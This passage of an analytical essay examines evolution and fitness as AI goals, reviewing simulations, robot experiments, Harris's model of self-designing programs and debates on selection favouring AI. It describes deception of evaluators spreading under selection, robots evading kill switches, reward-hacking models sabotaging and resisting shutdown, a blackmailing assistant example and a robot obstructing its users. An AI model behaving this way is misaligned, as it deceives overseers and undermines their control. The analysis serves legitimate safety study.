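| 1 | 2 A, 1 B | 1.6 | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| 2 | 4 A, 1 B | 1.6 | 4.6 | +2 |
| 3 | 1 A, 1 B | 1.6 | 1.6 | −3 |

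From step 1 to step 3, the replication rewards add up to 0.6, the difference between the final kin count (1.6) and the first (1). The temporary growth in between does not affect this total, but it counts toward the combined rewards, which add up to 8.8.

The apparent difference in the behaviour these two rewards encourage largely disappears if the learning algorithm discounts future rewards. Suppose each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, and an exact copy is born and lives for five steps. Under the replication reward, the agent gains 1 at the birth and loses 0.59 at the death, for a total of 0.41. Under the combined reward, it gains 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66 = 4.1. The combined total is ten times as large however long the copy lives, so over an unlimited future both rewards rank all plans in the same order.

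The replication reward and the combined reward can still differ if the agent's rewards stop when it dies. The replication reward then never subtracts the deaths of the surviving relatives, so it counts them as if they would live forever. The combined reward gives the agent nothing for their later lives, and Abrantes and colleagues added a final reward to make up for this.

The longevity reward differs more from the other two. An agent receives the full reward for its genotype as long as one copy is alive, and Rosseau and colleagues expect agents to discover reproduction because any single organism eventually dies. They set aside the possibility of immortal organisms, but a machine might come close to immortality if someone kept repairing it. This reward would then give it little reason to make exact copies of itself, except as a precaution.

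The agent would, however, have a reason to make inexact copies. Ten exact copies add nothing to its longevity reward, because they all count as one genotype. Ten relatives that each differ from it at a different one of its ten genes add 10 × 0.9 = 9. In the world that Rosseau and colleagues have in mind, genes mutate at random when agents breed, so an agent could increase its reward by having many children in the hope that some would mutate. The reward could therefore encourage a variety of new genotypes, although it is meant to encourage a lasting one.

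Rosseau and colleagues did not run any agents under these three rewards. They describe such experiments as future work, to be done in Neural MMO, a video game in which many agents forage and fight. They note that the combined reward corresponds to the one Abrantes and colleagues had already used, so the four stages and the cannibalism are evidence about that reward. For the longevity and replication rewards, they only say what they expect to happen.

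Rosseau and colleagues expect that some types may come into conflict when food is scarce. Suppose type A shares 60% of its genes with each of types B and C, but B and C share only 20% with each other. When food is plentiful, all three gain from one another's survival. When it is scarce, B and C may become enemies while A remains on good terms with both. Rosseau and colleagues suggest that A might mediate between them. It might also join one to exterminate the other, because it would rather keep one related type than see B and C destroy each other.

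### Robot fitness as longevity times task rate

Nguyen, Rodriguez Curras and colleagues (2025), in *Mutualisms as a framework for multi-robot collaboration*, adapted fitness to real robots by replacing offspring with tasks. They borrowed from mutualism, a relationship between two species that benefits both, like the one between figs and the wasps that pollinate them.

Their experiment used two small wheeled robots in an arena divided into areas of "land" and "water". The "rabbit" was faster and used less energy on land, and the "turtle" did so in water. Each had to reach its own goal points. They could travel separately, or the rabbit could carry the turtle on land and the turtle carry the rabbit in water. Nguyen and colleagues represented carrying by having one robot closely follow the other, and calculated the energy that real carrying would use.

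The energy a robot spends on moving is

E = ∫ m(p) c(p) dp

Here m(p) is the mass it moves at each point p of its path, and c(p) is the resistance of the ground there. The mass doubles when the robot carries its partner and is zero when its partner carries it. The robots also spend energy each time they join up, separate or change places. Three further equations define fitness:

longevity, L = battery capacity ÷ (energy for moving + energy for switching)

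task rate, T = goals reached ÷ time taken

robot fitness, F = L × T

Nguyen and colleagues compared four arrangements of land and water. When the terrain came in large blocks, both robots averaged higher longevity, task rate and fitness if they cooperated. When land and water alternated frequently, the losses from switching outweighed the benefits and the robots did better alone. As the blocks grew larger, the turtle began to benefit from cooperation before the rabbit did.

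This may be because, under their settings, the turtle saves more time than the rabbit by cooperating. On a course with 1 metre of land and 1 metre of water, the turtle would take 22.6 seconds alone and the rabbit 17.7, but together they would take 12.8. Each robot would use 2.92 joules to move alone, so neither has an advantage in energy.

Nguyen and colleagues describe robot fitness as the number of tasks a robot completes in its lifetime, but the units don't match this description. Longevity is one amount of energy divided by another, so it is a pure number, the number of times the robot could repeat the trip on a full battery. Task rate is in tasks per second, so the product of the two is also in tasks per second. To count lifetime tasks, one would have to multiply the task rate by a lifetime in seconds, or multiply longevity by the number of goals reached per trip.

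The difference can change which option looks better. Suppose the rabbit reaches one goal at the end of the 2-metre course. If it cooperates, it switches three times (to join up, to change places at the water's edge and to separate), using 0.95 joules each time. The calculation assumes switching takes no time.

| | Rabbit alone | Rabbit with turtle |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per trip (joules) | 2.92 | 3.38 |
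| Time per trip (seconds) | 17.7 | 12.8 |
| Longevity, L (trips per battery) | 12,967 | 11,183 |
| Task rate, T (tasks per second) | 0.056 | 0.078 |
| Robot fitness, L × T (per second) | 732 | 874 |
| Goals reached on one battery | 12,967 | 11,183 |

By the published formula, the rabbit is fitter when it cooperates, but cooperating means it completes about 1,800 fewer tasks before its battery runs out. The formula rewards the time saved on each trip, but speed has no effect on the energy a trip uses, so faster trips don't make the battery last for more of them. The formula may still be a useful score for someone who wants robots to be both quick and economical, but it is not equivalent to lifetime reproductive success, which has no unit of time. The error doesn't affect the finding that large blocks of terrain favour cooperation, since both components of fitness improved there.

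Replacing offspring with tasks makes fitness more useful to an engineer because the measure then reflects the designer's purpose. Unlike a bird's chicks, which count towards its fitness whether or not anyone wants them, a robot's goals count only because an engineer placed them. A robot that runs for years without reaching one has a fitness of zero. The robots didn't learn from this score or want to increase it; Nguyen and colleagues programmed their behaviour and calculated fitness afterwards. They add that a designer might reasonably care only about the task, or only about keeping a robot present for as long as possible.

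Roli and Kauffman (2020), in *Emergence of Organisms*, make a similar point about robotics in general. Designers decide in advance what is good for a robot and which sensors and moving parts it will need to obtain that good, whereas evolution fixed none of these beforehand. Roli and Kauffman do not object to this for practical purposes, but they do object when researchers use such robots as models of how living things adapt.

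### People in a world of kin-counting agents

Rewards for survival and copying produced capable agents. With the kin reward, agents learned to forage, to spare their relatives and to sacrifice themselves when this helped their families, although nobody had programmed these behaviours. The designers made violence possible by including attacks and letting killers take food, but they had not programmed the agents to attack their own families or eat their elders.

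The old agents' self-sacrifice also shows that an agent rewarded for spreading its genes need not try to preserve its own life. But the agents were generous only to kin. An agent gained nothing from the survival of a neighbour that shared none of its genes, and could gain food if that neighbour died.

None of these worlds contained people, so no experiment tested whether the agents would treat people acceptably. Under the formulas, a person has none of a machine's artificial genes, so h is zero and the person's life or death does not directly affect the machine's reward. Rosseau and colleagues expect agents with no genes in common to be indifferent to one another when resources are plentiful. When resources are scarce, the machine would have a reason to take what the person needs. It might still protect people who repaired it or supplied it with power, but only while they were useful.

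A designer could give people an artificial genotype that matched the machine's, so that the machine treated them as kin. The designer would have chosen this label because people matter, so the machine's concern for them would not come from evolution. The machine would also receive the same reward for a miserable person as for a happy one, because the kin reward depends on how many relatives are alive, not on how well they live.

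## What selection among machines would do to their values

A designer who writes survival and copying into a reward function chooses what the machine learns from, but Proposal 2 doesn't require that choice. If machines differ from one another, pass on their designs and leave unequal numbers of copies, the designs that leave more copies become more common, whatever the machines' values. The survivors' traits depend on what caused their designs to be copied.

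### Evolved robots

*Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) reviews experiments in which researchers bred small wheeled robots. A simple neural network controlled each robot, and a string of artificial genes set the strength of the network's connections. The genes were random at first, and an evolutionary algorithm bred the robots that scored best. The robots behaved competently within a few hundred generations.

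One experiment tested when robots would help one another. Ten robots shared an arena with small tokens, which one robot could push, and large tokens, which needed at least two. A robot that pushed a small token to the white wall earned one point for itself. A large token pushed there earned one point for every robot in the group. When the arena held only large tokens, the robots evolved to work together to push them in all 20 runs.

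When the arena held both kinds of token, the result depended on kinship. Suppose, with invented figures, that two robots can move one large token in the time each would need to move two small ones. If they choose the large token, each earns 1 point instead of 2, but the group earns 10 instead of 4. In groups of unrelated robots, most of those points go to competitors' genes, and the robots evolved to push small tokens. In groups of clones, every point goes to the same genes, and the robots mostly pushed large tokens, even though this lowered their own scores.

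Signalling followed the same pattern. Robots that found food could light up to show others where it was, but this increased competition for it. Related robots evolved to signal, while unrelated robots never did when the researchers selected the best individuals. Mitri, Floreano and Keller reported in 2009 that robots with conflicting interests evolved to suppress information. Selection can therefore make machines less informative to others without anyone asking for secrecy, though withholding information is milder than sending a false signal.

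These networks had fewer than 15 neurons, so the helpful robots can hardly have cared about their groups. Their helpfulness came from the rule for choosing parents. Copying the best individuals from mixed teams tends to produce selfish robots, while using teams of clones can produce generous ones. Thousands of copies of one AI program would resemble the clones and might cooperate with one another for the same reason, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they would also cooperate with people.

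In another experiment in the review, on self-maintenance, researchers scored robots for keeping their wheels turning fast and staying away from walls. A full battery lasted 50 steps and the test lasted 150, so a robot had to visit the charging area at least twice to keep moving. After 200 generations, the best robots explored the arena widely and went back to recharge when about 10% of their charge remained. The score included no points for recharging or staying "alive", but the robots evolved to recharge because a robot with a flat battery can't move.

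Selection also removed abilities that no longer improved the robots' scores. In a contest between predator and prey robots, the predators at one stage became so good at catching prey that they lost the ability to avoid walls. They almost always caught the prey before they would have hit a wall, so predators that couldn't avoid walls scored as well as those that could.

### Robots that reproduce

In these experiments people did the copying. In *Robot Evolution* (2021), Eiben, Ellers and colleagues consider physical robots that reproduce by themselves. In the kind of system they describe, a computer mixes or mutates the digital "genes" of parent robots, 3D printers make the body parts, and robot arms add ready-made processors, batteries and sensors. Eiben and colleagues expected the first such robots, at least partly autonomous, within a decade. These robots could adapt to places people can't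 easily reach, such as deep mines or other planets.

When robots evolve, the engineer designs the process that produces them rather than the robots themselves, and has less influence over the result. Eiben and colleagues warn that even unintelligent robots could strip an area of energy and materials if there were enough of them. They also expect some robots to do their task in harmful ways, for example by cutting up car tyres because the task calls for rubber. More speculatively, robots might become so much more capable or dependable than people that they run human life as parents run a child's.

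Eiben and colleagues' main proposal is to separate robots from the means of reproduction. If a central facility builds all the robots, people can count them, limit the number made each day, test new ones before release and stop the whole process with a "kill switch". Simulations could give some warning of where evolution is heading, although Eiben and colleagues admit that present methods cannot predict it in detail. Designers could also give robots suitable values, such as no wish to reproduce outside the facility.

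Evolution can undermine each of these controls. Values stored in genes can mutate, so someone would have to check that every new robot still had them. Robots that stopped reporting their data would be harder to monitor, so they might need a compulsory recorder like an aircraft's. In the most vivid example from Eiben and colleagues, a robot's big eyes or appealing sounds might lead someone to give it extra energy, let it reproduce or not switch it off. The robot needn't plan this, because appealing robots will leave more offspring if people are slower to switch them off.

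People might also come to think that an evolving population of robots deserves protection as a form of life, and that using the switch would be a kind of killing. Eiben and colleagues note that this could make people less willing to use the controls.

### Programs that design their successors

Software can change much faster than hardware. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris models programs that write the next generation of programs. Mutations in living things are small and random, but a program could design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it. Harris therefore represents evolution as a branching tree that never returns to an earlier program. Each program proposes its successors, and people decide how much computing power those successors receive, which is the program's fitness.

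If f̄(t) is the average fitness of the population in generation t, the total size of the population (before any limit on resources) grows by

Z(t + 1) = f̄(t) × Z(t)

The same equation holds for the descendants of any single program. Harris measures a program's long-run success by its *lineage exponent*, g, which is the factor by which its line of descendants multiplies per generation over the long run:

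g = limit, as s grows, of [f̄(0) × f̄(1) × … × f̄(s − 1)]^(1/s)

Here the formula averages over the program's own lineage. It takes an ordinary average within each generation and a geometric mean across generations, as in the earlier calculation for birds facing good and bad winters.

Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 but all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After ten generations, A's line has multiplied by 3 and B's by 512. A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2, although A's own fitness was three times B's. A program's ability to design good designers therefore matters more than its own performance.

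Harris proves that a descendant's exponent cannot be higher than its ancestor's, because the ancestor's exponent already includes the success of its best descendants. When every program has a well-defined exponent, the branches whose exponents fall below the founder's eventually shrink to a negligible share of the population, though they may flourish for a long time first.

### Why fitness need not rise

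One might expect the average fitness of such programs to keep rising. The biologist Ronald Fisher proved something like this for populations without mutation, where average fitness rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average fitness. If half the population has a fitness of 1 and half has 3, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average rises by 0.5 to 2.5 in the next generation.

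With mutation, the fittest type doesn't always win. Suppose one type has a fitness of 3 but loses half its offspring to fatal mutations, while another has a fitness of 2 and loses only a tenth. The first multiplies by 1.5 and the second by 1.8, so the less fit type wins. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest" because the winner sits on a broad plateau, where similar designs also do well, instead of on a narrow peak.

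If each self-designing program designs only one successor, slightly less fit than itself, fitness falls towards zero. Selection can't prevent this, because it acts only on the designs that the programs propose, and here there is never a second program to select.

Harris looks for conditions that would rule this out. A weak condition is that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a successor as fit as itself. If that chance is one in ten, the population's long-run growth factor is at least a tenth of the highest fitness that any program can reach. This lower bound is small, and average fitness can still rise and fall indefinitely.

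The stronger condition is that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, the average fitness converges on the highest level the programs can reach, and almost the whole population ends up close to that level. For example, suppose the limit is 2 and a tenth of each program's successors are locked copies. The unlocked population can then multiply by at most 1.8 each generation, while locked copies with a fitness of 2 multiply by 2. Over 50 generations, the ratio of these locked copies to unlocked programs grows by a factor of at least about 194.

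The drawback of this stability is that locked programs take over, and they no longer redesign themselves. This outcome is guaranteed only if fitness has an upper limit. Without one, a new program may be so fit that its successors vastly outnumber all the locked copies made before it, even if most of those successors are useless. This can happen repeatedly, each time filling much of the population with useless programs. Capping the computing power that any program's successors can receive would set the needed limit.

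### When usefulness follows fitness

High fitness is good for people only if it goes with usefulness. Harris assumes that programs with a given fitness have some average usefulness, which changes smoothly with fitness and has no extreme values. With locked copies and an upper limit on fitness, the population's expected usefulness then converges to the average usefulness of programs with the highest fitness.

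This can seem more reassuring than it is, because the theorem doesn't imply that the average at the top is high. People would also have to estimate that average from less fit programs, because they would not yet have seen the fittest ones. A benchmark that identifies good programs today may, after a thousand generations of selection for high scores, mostly identify programs that exploit it.

The result also fails if a single program can do unlimited damage. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 programs each provide people with 1 unit of value, and the other does 10,000 units of damage. The average value is about −9, though nearly every program is beneficial. If the possible damage is limited, the average recovers as harmful programs become rare enough, but if it is unlimited, the average can keep falling even as their share approaches zero. Convergence also takes time, and a disaster before then can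 matter more than the level the population would eventually have reached.

Harris then considers deception. He assumes that the number of copies a program gets depends on the sum of two contributions, one from its capability and one from misleading its human evaluators, and that programs pass on the two traits independently. With locked copies and an upper limit, evolution drives both traits to their maximum.

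Suppose, for example, that programs are either modest or able, and either honest or deceptive. A modest program produces 1 copy per generation and an able one produces 1.5. Deceiving the evaluators adds 0.3 copies. An honest program's value to people equals its number of copies, and deception reduces a program's value by 0.8. All four types start in equal numbers, and each produces only its own type.

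| | Copies per generation | Value to people | Share at start | Share after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest, honest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 25% | under 0.001% |
| Modest, deceptive | 1.3 | 0.2 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Able, honest | 1.5 | 1.5 | 25% | 2.5% |
| Able, deceptive | 1.8 | 0.7 | 25% | 97.3% |

The average number of copies rises from 1.4 to 1.79, while the average value to people falls from 0.85 to 0.72. The average value hardly changes for the first three generations because the growing share of capable programs offsets the growing share of deceptive ones, so the early results alone would not reveal the decline.

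Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. In the example, deception would then bring no extra copies. Able programs would still take over, and the average value would rise to 1.1, but half the programs would still be deceptive because nothing would select against deception. To remove it, evaluators would have to detect it and give deceptive programs fewer copies. If deception reduced a program's copies by 0.3 instead of increasing them, honest able programs would outnumber deceptive able ones by 87 to 1 after 20 generations. A penalty that applies only when evaluators notice the deception would not affect the more skilful deceivers.

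Programs can also evolve to exploit flaws in objective tests. The model's programs don't communicate, combine their code or adjust their designs to what people do, and it treats capability and deception as independent, which they may not be in practice. The model does show that deception can spread without any program wanting to survive, as long as programs that deceive people get copied more.

### Wild selection or breeding

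In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that AI development meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants leave more descendants, and offspring resemble their parents. Companies and governments compete, so they hand over more decisions to whichever systems work best. Hendrycks expects those systems to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by morals.

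In nature, animals help others when they share genes with them or can expect something in return. Hendrycks doubts that either condition will protect people from far more capable AI systems. Such systems can also copy themselves and change much faster than any animal, so selfish traits could develop quickly.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions cover a farmer's breeding programme as well as selection in the wild, but the conclusion that selection produces selfish creatures comes from the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Dog breeding meets all three conditions, yet it produced gentle animals, partly because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding.

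On this view, whether AI systems are wild or domesticated depends on who controls their reproduction. Today's systems are domesticated because people decide which ones to develop, copy and withdraw. Their evolution also differs from evolution in the wild because engineers make large, planned changes instead of small random ones, and companies borrow ideas from one another, which blurs the separate lines of descent that wild selection works on. Boudry and Friederich don't equate domestication with safety. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could develop AI weapons for their lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction.

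The reply identifies a gap in Hendrycks's argument. Competition favours whatever wins, which depends on the buyers and the rules, so it doesn't necessarily favour selfishness. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers wanted safety, regulators demanded it and accidents were expensive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures at the airline and contributed to its bankruptcy.

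But a breeder can select only for what he can observe. Darwin wrote, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, that man "can act only on external and visible characters". A plane crash is easy to see, and it harms the airline's own customers. Buyers have little ability to select against a program that misleads its evaluators without leaving obvious evidence, and little reason to select against one that serves its owner at a stranger's expense, which may sell very well.

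Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems are harder to understand than aircraft, but reply that farmers bred plants and animals successfully without knowing about genes. Breeding has risks too, since growers trying to improve potatoes have sometimes produced poisonous ones. Testing can reveal that a potato is poisonous, but an AI system might behave differently while it is being tested.

An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich find this objection nearly circular, because such a system must already be selfish. They add that the process would count as Darwinian only if selfishness built up over many generations without the designers responding, and they know of no convincing reason to expect that. Harris's later model partly answers this challenge. It explains how deception could build up unnoticed if evaluators sometimes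 reward a false impression, even with no selfishness at the start. It does not explain how a drive to dominate would build up.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems escaped human control and copied themselves freely, as domestic animals sometimes go feral, competition for computing time and money could produce the ruthless agents he fears. Their disagreement with him is therefore mostly about how likely people are to lose control of the copying, and how well people can see what they are selecting while they still have control.

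### Whether harm requires a drive to survive

Heylighen also argues that nobody need worry about AI systems wanting to enslave or exterminate people. An organism has to keep rebuilding its body, so selection gave it a drive to obtain and compete for the resources this requires. A language model has no body to rebuild. It produces answers for people, who also keep its power running. If the power failed, he says, the model would stop and do nothing to restore it. He expects AI to be submissive because developers and users select it for usefulness.

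Language models can do harm even though, as Heylighen rightly says, nobody bred them through generations of struggle for food and mates. He reports that chatbots have driven some people further into paranoia, psychosis or suicide by agreeing with them, and he attributes this harm to an excessive tendency to please.

Tests on trained models also suggest that machines can become harmful without being selected for survival. In the experiments on reward hacking, the models that learned to cheat went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage and attempts to avoid shutdown, although nobody had selected them for staying in operation or copying themselves. They may have learned to avoid shutdown from human writing, in which characters often fight to stay alive.

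Self-protection can also develop as a means to another goal, as it did in the robots that learned to recharge. Heylighen argues that intelligent systems can't pursue such means without limit, because nobody could work out every possible obstacle to a goal and how to remove it. That is true, but an agent can do damage if it finds a way around just one obstacle, such as a person about to switch it off.

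Heylighen also argues that language models choose plausible next steps and that human writing makes cruel steps implausible, so a model planning a paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material. This may well rule out the most bizarre plans, but not ordinary wrongdoing, which people write about constantly. Heylighen gives the example of an assistant that tries to save a user's job by blackmailing the user's boss. He expects developers to prevent this with guardrails, meaning training that teaches a model to refuse unethical acts. Still, the assistant in his example does serious harm without having a survival drive.

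A machine that protects itself only to finish a task has no reason to resist shutdown once the task is over, but one that values survival for its own sake would have a reason at any time, including when its owners wanted to retrain it. Because current models lack a drive to survive for its own sake, they may be easier to correct than evolved creatures would be, though they could still do harm before anyone corrects them.

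Heylighen advises against giving AI agents the power to reproduce independently. If they could copy themselves with variations, selection might favour those that spread fastest, whether or not they were useful. Agents that needed electricity to make copies might begin to compete with people for it. He shares Hendrycks's concern about systems that multiply by themselves, and his reassurance applies to systems that people keep and use.

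### What competition might remove

Boudry and Friederich suggest that even AI systems free of human control might escape blind selection. Very intelligent machines would presumably plan their own development, just as people have taken over the breeding of livestock. Boudry and Friederich see a long trend in which intelligence has reduced the role of natural selection.

A single AI system, or a group that kept to a common plan, could perhaps do this. Planning by many separate systems wouldn't have the same effect. If some planned to spread as widely as possible and others planned to write music, the systems that planned to spread would become more common, however carefully each had thought about its future.

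In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom worried that unrestrained evolution might keep producing complex and intelligent beings while eliminating everything people care about. Activities such as art, humour, play and friendship take time and resources. They may have helped our ancestors show their quality to partners and allies, but future minds might find more efficient ways to do that. Bostrom even considered a future in which highly capable systems have no conscious experience because its benefits no longer justify the resources it uses.

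Selection can remove a value that slows reproduction only slightly. Suppose one kind of machine doubles in number each generation, and another multiplies by only 1.9 because it uses some of its resources for things it enjoys. If the two kinds start in equal numbers, the first outnumbers the second by 13 to 1 after 50 generations and by 169 to 1 after 100. The enjoyments would disappear without anyone deciding against them, as wall avoidance did in the predator robots.

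This outcome assumes that the activities reduce the number of copies and that competition continues for long enough. The first assumption may not hold if people reward art or friendliness in machines, as dog buyers reward friendliness in dogs. Long generations also help protect human pleasures, since 100 human generations take about 2,700 years. Programs that designed a successor every month would get through 100 generations in a little over eight years.

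Bostrom thought that under some conditions the only remedy would be worldwide coordination to change what evolution rewards, so that beings with valuable lives could compete with beings without them. Such coordination would resemble a breeder's control over reproduction, extended to every competitor at once. Whoever exercised it would first have to decide which activities were worth protecting, and couldn't decide by looking at which ones spread.

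## Whether human evolution can tell a machine what to value

People who have to decide which values to protect from competition among machines might look to their own evolutionary history for guidance. A machine could serve human fitness (proposal 3), or it could adopt the wants that evolution gave people (proposal 4). Either way, it would work for people instead of its own survival, which removes some of the dangers of a machine whose goal is to multiply.

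### A household robot that maximises its user's fitness

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of giving AI systems goals that suit people), comes close to proposal 3 in *2.5. Evolution and Ethics*. He divides agents into evolved and constructed ones. An evolved agent looks after itself and its relatives. A constructed agent has no evolutionary interests, so in Dearnaley's view it inherits its purpose from its creators, and that purpose is to maximise their evolutionary fitness. He thinks it should care about its own condition only as a means of helping them.

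Suppose a household robot follows this rule, ordering supplies, booking appointments and giving advice to maximise its user's expected number of children. Three invented users show what it would do.

- A woman of 30 has decided not to have children. If the robot reorders her contraceptives on time, she can expect 0.02 children. If it lets them run out, she can expect 0.5.
- A couple want to adopt an unrelated child. They could otherwise expect to have one child of their own, but adoption would leave them with less time and money and reduce that figure to 0.6.
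- A man of 30 has a serious illness. Without treatment, he will live for about 10 years and can expect to have one child. Treatment would let him live for 50 years but make him infertile, and he can't store sperm beforehand.

| The user's decision | Children expected if the robot helps | Children expected if the robot obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Have no children | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Adopt a child | 0.6 | 1 |
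| Accept the treatment | 0 | 1 |

A robot that scored its actions by how many children its user had would score higher by obstructing her. It would let her contraceptives run out, and it would count her work, friendships and plans only if they led to births. If it used inclusive fitness, which also counts relatives' children, it might instead send her savings to her brother, because each extra child he had would count as half a child of hers.

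The robot would discourage the couple from adopting. If they adopted anyway, it would have no reason to protect the child except to keep the parents well enough to have other children. It would advise the sick man to refuse treatment, because he would father no children in the 40 years it would add to his life. (A utility function that added years of life to number of offspring would reverse this advice, but fitness doesn't count years separately.) Some people in his position would give up the treatment for the chance of a child, but the robot would give the same advice to a man who had never wanted one.

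Most people would object that the robot treats its users as a means of producing descendants. People who value children can still make this objection if they think that other things matter too and that whether to have children is the user's decision.

Proposal 3 is easiest to defend if the machine counts everyone's fitness instead of one user's. Such a machine would have a very strong reason to prevent human extinction. It couldn't satisfy its goal by drugging people into contentment, as a machine that maximised pleasure might. It might also support the adoption, since the child would be more likely to grow up, and it might value a childless nurse for the lives she saved.

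This helps with adoption but not reliably with the other two cases. Unless the woman's work or the man's extra years helped other families enough, the robot's goal would still favor pregnancy for her and no treatment for him. A designer could forbid the robot to deceive or coerce anyone, but the prohibition would then be protecting users from the robot's goal.

Dearnaley also writes that a constructed agent's goals should copy some combination of its creators' goals and their society's ethics. He thinks human wants track fitness fairly well in the conditions in which people evolved, so the two descriptions of the machine's purpose often agree. They conflict for these three users, and a robot that then follows the user's goals has moved from proposal 3 towards proposal 4.

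### Dearnaley's case for evolved human values

Dearnaley sets out a version of proposal 4 in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*. He imagines an AI system that already wants to help people and studies human values to help them better. It needs to know what "human values" means. One long-standing answer is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Dearnaley considers this too vague, because nobody knows whether the extrapolation would produce a single answer.

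He proposes instead that human values are the evolved adaptations that shape people's preferences about outcomes. These include a liking for flowers, honesty and temperatures of about 24°C. They also include the compromises that let people live together. For example, a person may want all the money in the bank but accept that most of it belongs to others.

Dearnaley sees an advantage in this definition because evolutionary psychology already studies these adaptations and can explain some human mistakes, such as eating sugar until it makes us ill. He admits that the field is immature and that many of its claims are untested stories. He offers the definition as a description of what the machine should investigate, not as a finished list of values.

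He also denies that evolved values amount to a utility function, because they don't rank every pair of outcomes. Suppose the possible futures are human extinction, a society that favours individual freedom, and a society that favours group cohesion. Evolved intuitions rank both societies above extinction but may not rank one society above the other. A utility function that scores the three futures 0, 1 and 2 fits these intuitions, and so does one that scores them 0, 2 and 1, but one that scores extinction highest does not. The machine therefore needs some other way to choose between the two societies, such as a vote.

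The machine also needs a way to deal with evolved wants that have become harmful. Dearnaley suggests a limited version of Yudkowsky's idea, in which the machine discusses with people what they would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. When a reader commented that his proposal continued Yudkowsky's more than it replaced it, he largely agreed. The machine would then learn from evolution which wants people start with, and use reflection to settle which of them it should act on.

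Dearnaley's discussion of AI rights shows how easily the standard can shift. People tend to feel moral concern for machines that talk and seem to have feelings. Dearnaley calls this a maladaptive mistake, because a well-made machine would care only about people and would decline any rights they offered. One reader replied that, by their moral intuitions, the suffering of any sentient being matters, whatever evolution implies. If human values are evolved preferences, that intuition should count as evidence about them. Dearnaley sets it aside because it doesn't serve human fitness, the standard of proposal 3. His better argument is that giving rights to a powerful machine with hostile goals could lead to human extinction. That argument needs no evolutionary theory, since nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction.

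### Cruelty, partiality and changed conditions

Another of Dearnaley's readers objected that human values conflict and that some are dangerous. People want dominance and high status as well as fairness, so a machine that copied all their values might not be safe. Dearnaley answered that his definition covers only the values most people share. He added that a machine should want people to survive without wanting the same for itself.

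This argument deals with a machine that seeks power for itself, but not with one that helps its owner dominate others. To prevent that, the machine needs a rule for resolving conflicts between people. Dearnaley relies on the evolved sense of fairness, by which every member of a group counts. The reader pointed out that people evolved to be fair mainly to their own group, and concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley replied that in a world of eight billion people with nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as the group. That is a good reason, but it comes from considering the consequences of war, not from the evolved preference.

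People may have no fixed preference between favoring their own group and including outsiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* describes the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Rachell Powell's theory that humans evolved both tribal and inclusive tendencies. Signs of threat from outsiders, such as competition or disease, bring out the tribal tendencies, and safer conditions bring out the inclusive ones. The threat need not be real, so politicians can stir up tribal tendencies by making people feel threatened.

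If Buchanan and Powell are right, a machine that studied people during a war would find different values from one that studied them in peacetime. Dearnaley allows for values that depend on circumstances, such as a stronger preference for cohesion among people who grew up in danger. But a list of such values doesn't determine which circumstances a machine should help to create. A machine that could make people either frightened or secure would influence the values it was supposed to serve.

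Culture further widens the range of things people value. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) proposes a framework for how culture shapes the values people acquire. Evolution may explain why people care about status, for instance, but a person's society affects whether they seek it through wealth, scholarship or large families.

### Starting from the values mammals share

Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay suggested in 2017 that designers could start with the emotions and motives that humans share with other mammals. They drew on affective neuroscience, the study of how brains produce emotions. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* (2017) describes their informal division of human values into three parts: mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution.

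They intended this to help machines infer people's goals from their behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Almost any action fits many possible goals. A machine that sees a father run into a burning house could infer that he likes heat, wants exercise or has left his wallet inside. If it already expects mammals to protect their young, it will quickly consider that his child may be inside.

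Knowledge of mammals could reduce the number of observations a machine needs to identify the true goal. Suppose there are 100 possible goals, and each observation is four times as likely under the true goal as under any other. If the machine starts by giving all the goals equal probability, it needs six observations to reach 95% confidence in the true one. If knowledge of mammals leads it to give the true goal a 50% probability at the start, it needs only three.

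The same assumption makes the machine slower to recognize an exception. If the household robot started out 98% sure that the childless woman wanted children, it would need five such observations to become 95% sure that she didn't, compared with three if it had started undecided. It could still learn this, and could do so faster by asking her.

Designers would also have to choose which mammals to learn from. Male lions that take over a pride tend to kill the cubs of other males, which biologists regard as a probable adaptation. Sarma and Hay's idea works best if it is limited to motives that humans clearly share. *AI Safety and Reproducibility* acknowledges major disputes in the relevant sciences and calls the division only one possible framing. A follow-up, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), proposes another division, which the machine would refine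 through observation and contact with people. Some neuroscientists still support the broader idea, and one argues in the neuroscience publication *The Transmitter* that brains could inspire AI safety as well as AI capabilities.

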